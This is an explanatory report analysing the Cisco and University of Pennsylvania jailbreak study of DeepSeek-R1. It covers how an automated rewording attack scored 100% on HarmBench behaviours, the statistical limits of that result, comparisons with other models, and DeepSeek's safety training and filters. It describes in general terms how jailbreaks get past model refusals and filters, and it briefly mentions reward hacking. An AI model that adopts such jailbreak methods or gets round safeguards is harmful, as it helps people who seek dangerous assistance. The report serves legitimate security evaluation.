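# The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania jailbreak study of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025)

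## What the study tested and how it scored a model

On 31 January 2025 six researchers reported in a Cisco blog post, *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, that an automated attack had got DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help with all 50 of the harmful requests they tried. Yaron Singer, Amin Karbasi and Paul Kassianik worked at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought in 2024. Hamed Hassani and George Pappas worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and Mahdi Sabbaghi was affiliated with both. The researchers also tested five other models, and the attack failed on at least some requests with each of them. They suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might explain the difference.

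### The model and its safeguards

DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", one of the strongest American models of the time. People could use R1 on DeepSeek's website, and developers could connect their own software to it through a paid interface (an API). R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, or weights, for free and run it themselves. Its licence allowed commercial use.

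Training reportedly cost about $6 million, far less than American companies were spending. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the company's claims of cheap, efficient AI rattled the stock market by casting doubt on American firms' supposed advantages. DeepSeek's app became the most popular on Apple's App Store, according to Tom's Guide's *Cisco study shows DeepSeek is very susceptible to attacks*. Many people were discussing how good R1 was, but Singer and colleagues thought that few were discussing its safety.

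R1 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company rewarded an early version for correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic. As training went on, the chains of thought grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

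Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trained refusals, which are part of the model itself, from filters that a company places around a model to screen its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model gets the trained refusals but none of the company's filters.

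### Fifty behaviours from HarmBench

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public test set that Mazeika and colleagues built because researchers were measuring jailbreaks in at least nine incompatible ways. It has 510 "behaviours", each a single harmful task, such as writing a program that secretly records what someone types. An attacker may word the task however they like. The HarmBench team read the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote tasks by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed tasks that many people might want done for innocent reasons. Of the behaviours, 400 use only text and 110 include an image.

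Singer and colleagues drew 50 behaviours uniformly at random, but it's not obvious from what pool. In their method section they describe HarmBench as 400 behaviours in seven categories of harm, but in their summary they write that their 50 covered six. HarmBench's seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm.

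The most likely explanation is that the 50 tasks came only from HarmBench's "standard" behaviours. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which the same six people dated four days after the post, describes a uniform sample of 50 tasks from that group and also reports a 100% attack success rate against DeepSeek. Mazeika and colleagues divide HarmBench's text behaviours into 200 standard ones, 100 about copyright, and 100 "contextual" ones, which come with a passage of background text. Because copyright is a separate group, a sample of standard behaviours would leave six categories. If copyright is the missing category, chance is unlikely to explain its absence, since a random 50 from all 400 would contain about a dozen copyright tasks on average, and would contain none less than once in a million draws.

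The choice of task pool affects how hard a perfect score was to reach. Mazeika and colleagues count a copyright task as a success only if the model reproduces the protected text, and attacks in their own tests had relatively low success there. By that rule, 100% on a sample from the full 400 tasks would have required R1 to reproduce protected text about a dozen times. The standard group leaves out the copyright tasks, but it also leaves out the contextual tasks, on which attacks did considerably better. So using the standard group didn't make the whole test easier, but it probably removed the tasks most likely to prevent a perfect score.

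The standard tasks are also plainer. Mazeika and colleagues relied on the contextual and image tasks to test whether a model would give help that a person couldn't easily get from a search engine, and they did not require every task to test this.

### The attack, the settings and the checking

In the attack, software rewords each request until one version works or the attempts run out. Singer and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of AI Defense, a Cisco product, and in the same post they recommend that businesses use third-party guardrails. The post therefore advertises a line of business as well as reporting an experiment.

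The team ran the target models at temperature 0. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Temperature sets how random the choice is. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply each time. Singer and colleagues call this "the most conservative setting" and chose it to make their results reproducible.

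"Conservative" is a fair description of temperature 0, because it removes the randomness that helps an attacker who can try many times. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to Meta's older Llama 2 models under 49 settings, 49 times each. When they counted one reply per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of the 49 replies gave help, the rate rose with temperature. Because R1 was tested at temperature 0, each success against it should have come from the wording of the prompt rather than from luck in the sampling.

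R1 may not have run at temperature 0. According to DeepSeek's undated developer guide, the temperature setting has no effect on its reasoning model, and trying to change it produces no error message. If this was already true in January 2025, a team using DeepSeek's own API could have asked for 0 and got something else. A team running the downloaded weights could have set the temperature to 0, but DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for those, including in benchmark tests, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. The 50 successes are real in either case, but both possibilities make the result harder to reproduce than the study's description implies.

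Singer and colleagues used automatic methods to detect refusals, then had people verify the jailbreaks. The human check removes false successes, since a reply can avoid refusing and still be no help, for example by changing the subject. It wouldn't necessarily catch a real jailbreak that the software had labeled a refusal. That error can't have affected DeepSeek-R1's score of 100%, but it could have made the other models look safer than they were.

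The authors don't define how much help a reply had to contain to count as a successful attack. Under HarmBench's own rule, a reply counts if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if the code it wrote doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence. Sabbaghi and colleagues used HarmBench's automatic judge in their February paper and checked every proposed jailbreak by hand, so the January test probably followed a similar rule. If it did, the score measures how often the attack got R1 to attempt the task, not whether R1's instructions would have worked.

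The assessment cost less than $50 in total. That is under 17 cents per behaviour for each model if the figure covers all six models, or under a dollar per behaviour if it covers only R1. Either way, almost anyone who could write or obtain the software could afford the attack.

### What 100% counts

Singer and colleagues define attack success rate as the percentage of behaviours for which they found a jailbreak. As a formula:

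$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of behaviours with at least one successful attempt}}{\text{number of behaviours tested}} \times 100\%$$

The attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked, however many attempts that took. Suppose a tester tries four behaviours, with up to ten attempts at each. The model helps on the first attempt at behaviour A, the third at B and the tenth at C, and refuses all ten attempts at D. It has complied with three of 24 prompts, or 12.5%, but the attack success rate is three behaviours out of four, or 75%. If the last attempt at D had worked, the rate would have been 100%, even though the model refused 20 of the 24 prompts.

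R1's score therefore means that for each of the 50 behaviours, the attack found at least one wording that worked. R1 may have refused many prompts along the way, or hardly any. The authors suggest a stronger result when they write that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which matches their definition only if "prompt" means behaviour. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also reported the stronger result, that all of the jailbreak attempts had succeeded.

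Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while published figures usually give the share of goals that an attacker achieved. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues use the same term for the percentage of individual test prompts that bring out a behaviour. The January study therefore used HarmBench's tasks but a different measure.

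The gap between the two measures can be very large. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of working, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The calculation is only a rough guide to an attack like the one on R1, because it assumes independent attempts and successive rewordings of a request aren't independent. But it shows why a score of this kind means little unless you know how many attempts were made.

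Counting this way still makes sense because someone who wants instructions for a crime needs only one reply that contains them, and forty earlier refusals delay that person only a little. Security teams are often right to ask whether an attacker can get through, but that is a different question from how R1 behaves when an ordinary user makes an ordinary bad request.

### What the authors did not report

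Singer and colleagues published neither the prompts that worked nor R1's replies. Readers asked for examples and a procedure in the comments under the post. Holding back working jailbreaks is reasonable, but the researchers also left out the maximum number of attempts per behaviour, which would have helped attackers very little.

The researchers also didn't report how often R1 complied with the 50 requests before they were reworded. This is probably the most important omission, because the 100% attack success rate is compatible with two different cases. R1 may have refused nearly all of the original requests, which would mean it had working safeguards that a determined attacker could defeat, or it may have complied with most of them, which would mean it had little for an attack to defeat.

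Other models show how far apart the two numbers can be. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study, whose authors had reported that a small Llama 2 model complied with 31% of them when asked once. They then sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one compliant reply for 83%. No one had devised a clever attack at all. (Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, so the levels themselves don't carry over to HarmBench.)

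It is also unclear how the team accessed R1. They could have used DeepSeek's service, run the downloaded weights, or used another company's copy. DeepSeek's service has a filter around the model, which the company calls a risk control system. A 100% score would mean that the attack had beaten this filter as well as the model's training only if the team had tested the service, because the downloaded weights don't include the filter. One commenter asked which size of R1 the team had used, since DeepSeek had released six smaller models alongside the full one. The post refers only to "DeepSeek R1", which suggests the full model.

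The last gap is that Singer and colleagues don't say whether their software and human checkers judged R1's chain of thought, its final answer, or both. DeepSeek's API returns the two separately, and the user can see both. If the study judged both, some of the 50 successes could be cases in which R1 gave harmful details in its reasoning but refused in its final answer. DeepSeek considered this possibility in training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company graded the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness, but graded only the final part for helpfulness.

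## How DeepSeek-R1 compared with five other models

Singer and colleagues ran their attack on five other models and wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That description is fair for three of the five, but it is hard to defend for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, where the attack succeeded on 48 of the 50 behaviours.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Reasoning model | Behaviours jailbroken (of 50) | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
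|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Yes | No | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | No | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | No | No | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | No | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | No | Yes | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The post gives the rivals' scores only in a chart, and some outlets made mistakes copying them. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, on the news site Futurism, gives 96% for Llama and 26% for o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* lists the 86% figure under "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name seems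 to combine GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Gemini's 64% attack success rate has the weakest support in the press. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* reports it but gives the wrong score for Claude. CSIS reported 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini as the shares of harmful prompts that the models blocked, when they are the shares that got through. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, its attack success rate would have been 14%, but SecurityWeek reported that every model between o1 and R1 scored from 36% to 96%. The best confirmation is the researchers' own paper, in which Sabbaghi and colleagues list 96% for Llama, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini and 36% for Claude.

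The post also has a table of results by category of harm. It adds nothing for R1, which gave way on every behaviour and therefore in every category. Describing a similar chart, Sabbaghi and colleagues say that Claude resisted better than the other models in every category except cyber intrusion, where o1-preview and Gemini did better. But the 50 behaviours are spread over six categories, with about eight in each, so a single behaviour can change a category's score by about 12 percentage points.

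### How much fifty behaviours can show

A different random sample of 50 behaviours would probably have given somewhat different scores, and the 95% intervals in the table account for this. If the attack's true success rate against R1, over all behaviours of this kind, were 92.9%, it would succeed on all 50 sampled behaviours only 2.5% of the time ($0.929^{50} \approx 0.025$). Lower rates would make that result even less likely, so R1's interval starts at about 93%. Llama's interval runs from about 86% to 99.5% and overlaps most of R1's.

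Fisher's exact test can compare R1 with each of the other models. In 100 trials between them, Llama withstood the attack twice and R1 never did. If the two were equally easy to jailbreak, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (p ≈ 0.49), so the result is no evidence of a difference. GPT-4o withstood the attack seven times, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries (p ≈ 0.01). For Gemini, which withstood it 18 times, the probability is about one in a million, and for Claude and o1-preview it is lower still.

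Fisher's test assumes that each model faced its own separate sample. If every model faced the same 50 behaviours, as the post's description suggests, the right test is a paired one, such as McNemar's. This test ignores the behaviours on which two models had the same result and looks only at those on which they differed. It normally requires results for each behaviour, which the researchers didn't publish. R1's perfect score gets around the problem, because every behaviour that a rival withstood is one on which R1 gave way. There are two such behaviours for Llama and seven for GPT-4o, and all of them point the same way. The question is then how often two coins, or seven, would all land on the same side:

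$$p_{\text{Llama}} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5 \qquad p_{\text{GPT-4o}} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016$$

The answers barely change. But the result for GPT-4o is weaker than it looks, because comparing R1 with five models makes it more likely that at least one striking gap will appear by chance. A common but rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.01. The p-value for GPT-4o is slightly above that on both tests, while those for Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are well below it.

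Fifty behaviours are too few to distinguish R1's 100% attack success rate from Llama's 96%, so the results don't show that the two models were equally vulnerable. For the paired test to give a p-value below 0.05, the models must differ on at least six behaviours, all in the same direction. If Llama continued to resist 4% of attacks and R1 none, the researchers would have needed to test about 150 behaviours to expect six such differences. HarmBench has 200 standard behaviours, and the whole assessment cost less than $50, so a larger test would have been affordable.

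One commenter under the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better" in the chart, and the trade publication CX Today wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than those two models.

### The second score for o1-preview

The researchers submitted their paper three days after the post appeared. It repeats the 100% for DeepSeek and the scores above for four of the other models, but it gives 56% for o1-preview instead of 26%. Neither text includes a reason for the change. The version that Sabbaghi and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025 also gives 56%.

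The higher figure cuts R1's gap with o1-preview from 74 points to 44. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the other models changes. In January, o1-preview was the most resistant of the six, although its lead over Claude was only five behaviours and could easily have been luck (p ≈ 0.39). With the paper's figure, Claude is the most resistant, by ten behaviours. Singer and colleagues wrote that o1 "blocks a majority of adversarial attacks", but at 56% the model resisted only 22 of the 50 behaviours.

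A different random sample of behaviours is unlikely to explain a change this big. The January interval for o1-preview ends at 40%, and if nothing else had changed, two separate random samples would differ by as much as 30 points in fewer than 1% of cases. The intervals in the table account only for luck in the choice of behaviours, so a change in the attack, the settings or the judging can move a score well outside them.

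The paper has plenty of evidence on how much the scores depend on the attack used. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried nine attacks, counting variants, on each of the other five models. They report only one for R1, the same one that produced the corresponding scores for Llama, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

| Model | Lowest score of nine attacks | Highest score of nine attacks | Score under the attack used on R1 |
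|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 36% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 6% | 56% | 56% |

Depending on the attack, the attack success rate ranges from 6% to 56% for o1-preview and from 34% to 96% for Llama. The ranking of the models can also change with the attack. Under two attacks from earlier research, o1-preview resisted slightly better than Claude, but it did clearly worse than Claude under the attack used on R1.

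The study reports results for only one attack, so it can't show whether R1 would have scored far below 100% under a weaker attack, as every other model did, or stayed near 100% whatever the researchers tried. The second outcome would have been much stronger evidence of missing safeguards.

R1 also isn't the only model to have had a 100% attack success rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran seven attacks on a group of smaller models, under conditions that gave them more access to the models' workings. One was R2D2, which the HarmBench team had trained specifically to resist jailbreaks. Its attack success rate ranged from 0% under one attack to 100% under two others. R2D2 had safeguards that worked against some attacks and failed completely against others, and R1's 100% could have the same explanation.

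### Was the comparison fair?

The two open-weight models, R1 and Llama, had the highest scores. The other four ran on their developers' servers. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, o1 and Gemini had a content filter that cut off the reply when triggered. They tested Llama without Llama Guard, the separate filter model Meta offers for it. The scores for o1-preview and Gemini therefore measure a model plus a filter, while Llama's measures the model alone. R1's could measure either, since the researchers didn't say how they accessed the model.

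The same paper also covers Cygnet, a variant of a small Llama model that its developers had hardened against attacks. None of the nine attacks succeeded against it more than 2% of the time, and Sabbaghi and colleagues credit a strict safety filter with stopping almost all of their attempts. Most filters are presumably weaker. Those on o1 and Gemini blocked requests inconsistently, and the researchers repeated a blocked request before counting it as a refusal, which if anything raised the attack success rates for those two models.

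Whether the filters make the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A business choosing between services has good reason to compare them as sold, filters included. Finding out whether a developer's training produced a model that refuses harmful requests requires comparing the models without filters, and the January scores can't be used for that. The post addresses both purposes, since it recommends guardrails to businesses and also draws a conclusion about how DeepSeek trained R1.

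The models' settings also differed. Singer and colleagues write that they ran the target models at temperature 0, but they note in the paper that o1 didn't allow this at the time. Its replies and its filter's decisions therefore varied from one attempt to the next. This could have helped an attacker with many attempts a little against o1-preview, so it probably didn't make the model look safer.

The comparison mixed reasoning and non-reasoning models, but reasoning alone can't explain R1's result, because the two reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, had the highest and lowest attack success rates of the six in January. Tests of closely related models also show no general penalty for reasoning. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which counts individual attempts, attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against R1 and 39.1% against its non-reasoning counterpart. For a similar pair from the Qwen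 family, the rates were 39.1% with reasoning and 38.8% without. The difference can be much larger for a particular model. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a 2026 study of 15 models, found that Grok 4.1 Fast's attack success rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning mode on, in tests that continued the conversation after the model replied.

Errors in judging can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack actually succeeds half the time against each of two systems. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors and is as large as the gap between R1 and GPT-4o.

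The scoring method can greatly change how vulnerable a model appears. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests each. Both models looked defenceless when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, with scores of 98% for Vicuna and 100% for Qwen3. When a larger language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were, the scores fell to 64% for Vicuna and 4% for Qwen3.

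The January test was better protected against this than most, because people checked the replies that the automatic judge had marked as jailbreaks. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe a strict version of this check in their paper, in which three experts who didn't know which attack had produced a reply all had to agree that it was a jailbreak. If the researchers did the same in January, few of the 50 jailbreaks recorded for R1 are likely to be false. The other five models' scores are less certain, because the reviewers never saw any jailbreaks that the automatic judge had missed.

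### Which differences hold up

R1 was easier to jailbreak with this attack than Gemini, Claude and o1-preview, at least as the researchers accessed those models. The gaps are at least 36 percentage points and remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap with o1-preview remains even if the higher figure for that model is used. Only a large amount of judging error could close these gaps. How much of each gap comes from the models' training rather than from filters is unknown.

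The evidence for a difference between R1 and Llama is very weak. The evidence for a difference between R1 and GPT-4o is stronger but not conclusive. The 14-point gap between them probably reflects a real difference under this one attack, but another attack in the same paper reached 94% against GPT-4o. That is only three behaviours short of R1's 100%, too few to show a difference (p = 0.25 on the paired test). Taking the best of nine attacks favours the attacker, but real attackers can do the same.

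So the scores support a narrower claim than the one Singer and colleagues made in the post, that R1 lacked robust guardrails "compared to other frontier models". In the July 2025 version of their paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues still write that the model lacks robust guardrails but omit the comparison.

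## Whether cheap training weakened the safeguards

To explain R1's score, Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient methods, "including reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation, and distillation", may have compromised the model's safety mechanisms. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

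The suggestion runs together three hypotheses that could be true or false separately:

- **Low spending:** a small training budget leaves a model with weaker safeguards.
- **Reasoning training:** rewarding a model for solving problems makes it more willing to help with harmful requests, or makes safety training work less well.
- **Little safety effort:** DeepSeek did too little to teach R1 to refuse, whatever its budget and methods.

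The January study did not test whether cheap training weakened the safeguards. A test would need models that differ in only one respect, but the six models differed in size, data, developer and filters. One commenter under the post asked how confident its authors were, and thought it more accurate to say that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text from web pages and e-books. The company had already used the same base to make DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model it released in December 2024.

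It first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each reasoning problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, and DeepSeek added a reward for using the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

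$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each correct one gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely, including the reasoning that led to them, whether or not that text is harmful.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek scored only the final answer and its format during reinforcement learning, and deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. This contradicts Singer and colleagues, who write that reinforcement learning rewards accurate intermediate steps as well as correct final answers. The model's self-checking emerged from the same reinforcement learning, so "self-evaluation" was not a separate training method.

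DeepSeek then trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for not mixing languages.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions, and trained on all of them. This stage started afresh from V3-Base, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).
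4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless as well as better at reasoning.

DeepSeek did train R1 for safety. It built a separate model to score harmlessness, using 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, and collected 12,000 questions for R1 to practise on. But it used the helpfulness and harmlessness scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek said it limited this training because more of it can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without getting better.

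Those 400 steps probably included little safety training. In the earlier round, each step used 32 questions, and DeepSeek kept most of the same settings. If it kept this one, 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions of all kinds, including mathematics and ordinary chat, so R1 would have trained on only a fraction of the 12,000 harmlessness questions.

"Compromised" also fits R1's training history poorly. V3-Base had no refusal training, so the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero had no trained refusals to damage. Separately, reasoning training could have made the later safety training less effective.

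Distillation, as the post describes it, can't have weakened R1's safeguards, because DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models after training it. It may well have weakened the safeguards of those smaller models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the version DeepSeek trained on R1's examples. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies, the share of safe replies fell from 52.9% to 46.0%. On a test of harmful coding requests, it fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. DeepSeek gave the smaller models no reinforcement learning, so they missed the harmlessness stage. The reasoning examples may not be the cause of the decline, because earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite found that further training in general can erode a model's safeguards.

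### What the training cost

DeepSeek later published a much smaller figure than the post's $6 million, covering only the work specific to R1 and assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each H800 chip:

| Work | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

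Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek spent roughly the $6 million on the base model and the $294,000 on top of that. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* similarly estimates about $5.3 million for the base model. About 95% of the money therefore went on teaching a model to predict text. A larger budget for that would probably have produced a more capable model, but I see no reason it would have made the model refuse more requests.

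The computing for more safety training would also have been cheap. DeepSeek could have repeated all four stages of R1's training for another $82,000. The table leaves out salaries and the cost of labelling data, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on safety overall, but computing costs don't seem to have prevented more safety training.

The post also contrasts the $6 million with "the billions spent by companies like OpenAI", which compares the cost of training one model with the spending of whole companies. Scientific American puts the cost of rival models at tens of millions of dollars. Llama 3.1 405B was one of these more expensive models, and the January attack still succeeded on 96% of behaviours. Small models can also be very good at refusing harmful requests. When Marjanović and colleagues sent 200 HarmBench requests without any jailbreak, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which has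 9 billion parameters, gave harmful replies to 0.5% of them, compared with 30.0% for R1, which has 671 billion.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

The best evidence on R1's safeguards comes from DeepSeek. The company published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, and added details about safety in response to reviewers. Its safety report is in the supplement and in a revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

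DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was safe, unsafe or a rejection. DeepSeek tested its own models both with and without its risk control system, the filter around its hosted service. This system checks the user's message for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety rules. The system withdraws or keeps the reply based on V3's judgment.

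| Model | Unsafe replies, direct questions | Unsafe replies, jailbreaks | Rejections, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| R1 with risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
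| V3 with risk control system | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

The biggest gap in the January study is that it didn't include R1's compliance before the attack reworded the prompts. The figures for direct questions help fill that gap. R1 gave unsafe replies to about a quarter of DeepSeek's direct questions, close to the 30.0% that Marjanović and colleagues found on HarmBench. Its safeguards therefore worked most of the time against plain requests and mostly failed against jailbreaks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for DeepSeek's language models in general.

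DeepSeek concludes that R1 without the filter has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where the two models are about three points apart. But under jailbreaks, R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's, although other companies' models were tested with whatever filters those companies use.

DeepSeek's percentages are based on single replies, whereas in the January study a behaviour counted as jailbroken if any attempt worked. As a rough guide, if attempts were independent and each had the success rate in the table, four attempts would jailbreak R1 on more than 99.9% of questions, and ten would jailbreak V3 on about 99%. V3 might therefore also have scored close to 100% in January, even though it was much harder to jailbreak on any one attempt.

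DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, scoring models by the percentage of safe replies. R1 scored 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it. Its unfiltered score rose to 58.0 when the chain of thought was hidden, so R1 often wrote something harmful in its reasoning that didn't appear in its final answer. V3 scored 67.0 without the filter, so most of the gap between the two models came from R1's visible reasoning.

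DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright tasks, such as requests for song lyrics, but these can't explain all of it. If the company used all 400 text behaviours, a score of 35.0 means about 260 unsafe replies. Only 100 of the behaviours concern copyright, so at least 160 of the other 300 must also have drawn unsafe replies. Copyright could explain a larger share of the unsafe replies when only the final answers are counted, because R1 gave about 168 in that case.

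Copyright explains even less of the January result, because that sample probably contained no copyright tasks. Marjanović and colleagues used 200 requests, none of them about copyright, and R1 gave harmful replies to 72.5% of them under attack.

### Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3

R1 and V3 share a base model, so the cost of training that base can't explain a difference in their safeguards. Their later training differs in several ways, including the reasoning examples, the reinforcement learning and probably the amount of safety training. A difference in safeguards could therefore come from reasoning training, weaker safety training or both.

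Two other teams compared the original R1 and V3. In the table below, the HarmBench results come from Marjanović and colleagues. The other results come from Zhou and colleagues, with their safe percentages converted to unsafe percentages.

| Test | V3, harmful or unsafe | R1, harmful or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| HarmBench, under attack | 66.0% | 72.5% |
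| AirBench, regulations and policies | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Harmful coding requests | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 100% | 100% |

R1 did worse on most of these tests, but it did clearly better on AirBench, the largest of them. On HarmBench, the gap on direct requests is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005), but the gap under attack could be (p ≈ 0.16). Much of the gap on direct requests came from those about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful replies to 46.4% and V3 to 3.6%. Gemma and a small Llama model refused far more direct requests than R1 but did no better under attack, so the attack was apparently strong enough to hide most differences between models.

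Zhou and colleagues also describe how reasoning might affect refusals. An ordinary model usually refuses at once, whereas R1 tends to refuse only if its chain of thought addresses safety and concludes that the request is unacceptable. A jailbreak that steers the reasoning towards an innocent interpretation could therefore prevent the refusal, which might be why jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate so much more than V3's in DeepSeek's test. This mechanism is plausible, but I know of no experiment that isolates it in R1.

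Reasoning training also seems to make the failures worse. In the phishing test, where both models took part in every attack, an automatic grader rated R1's social engineering skills at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. A more capable model can be more useful to a criminal even if it complies no more often.

There is also evidence beyond the January scores that reasoning doesn't have to weaken safeguards. Among the non-DeepSeek models in DeepSeek's own table, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest rate of unsafe replies under jailbreaks. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini replied safely to 80.9% of the cyberattack requests, compared with 7.4% for R1. Filters may account for part of OpenAI's advantage, but nobody outside the company could test these models without them.

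Later DeepSeek models reverse the gap. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for updated versions of both models on 96 jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time against V3-0324, the non-reasoning model, and 39.6% against R1-0528, the reasoning model. On direct requests the two models had almost identical rates, 30.8% and 30.0%. DeepSeek's V3.1 can run with or without reasoning, and jailbreaks succeeded 25.0% of the time with it and 34.4% without, though a gap that small could be chance. Jailbreaks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller open-weight reasoning model.

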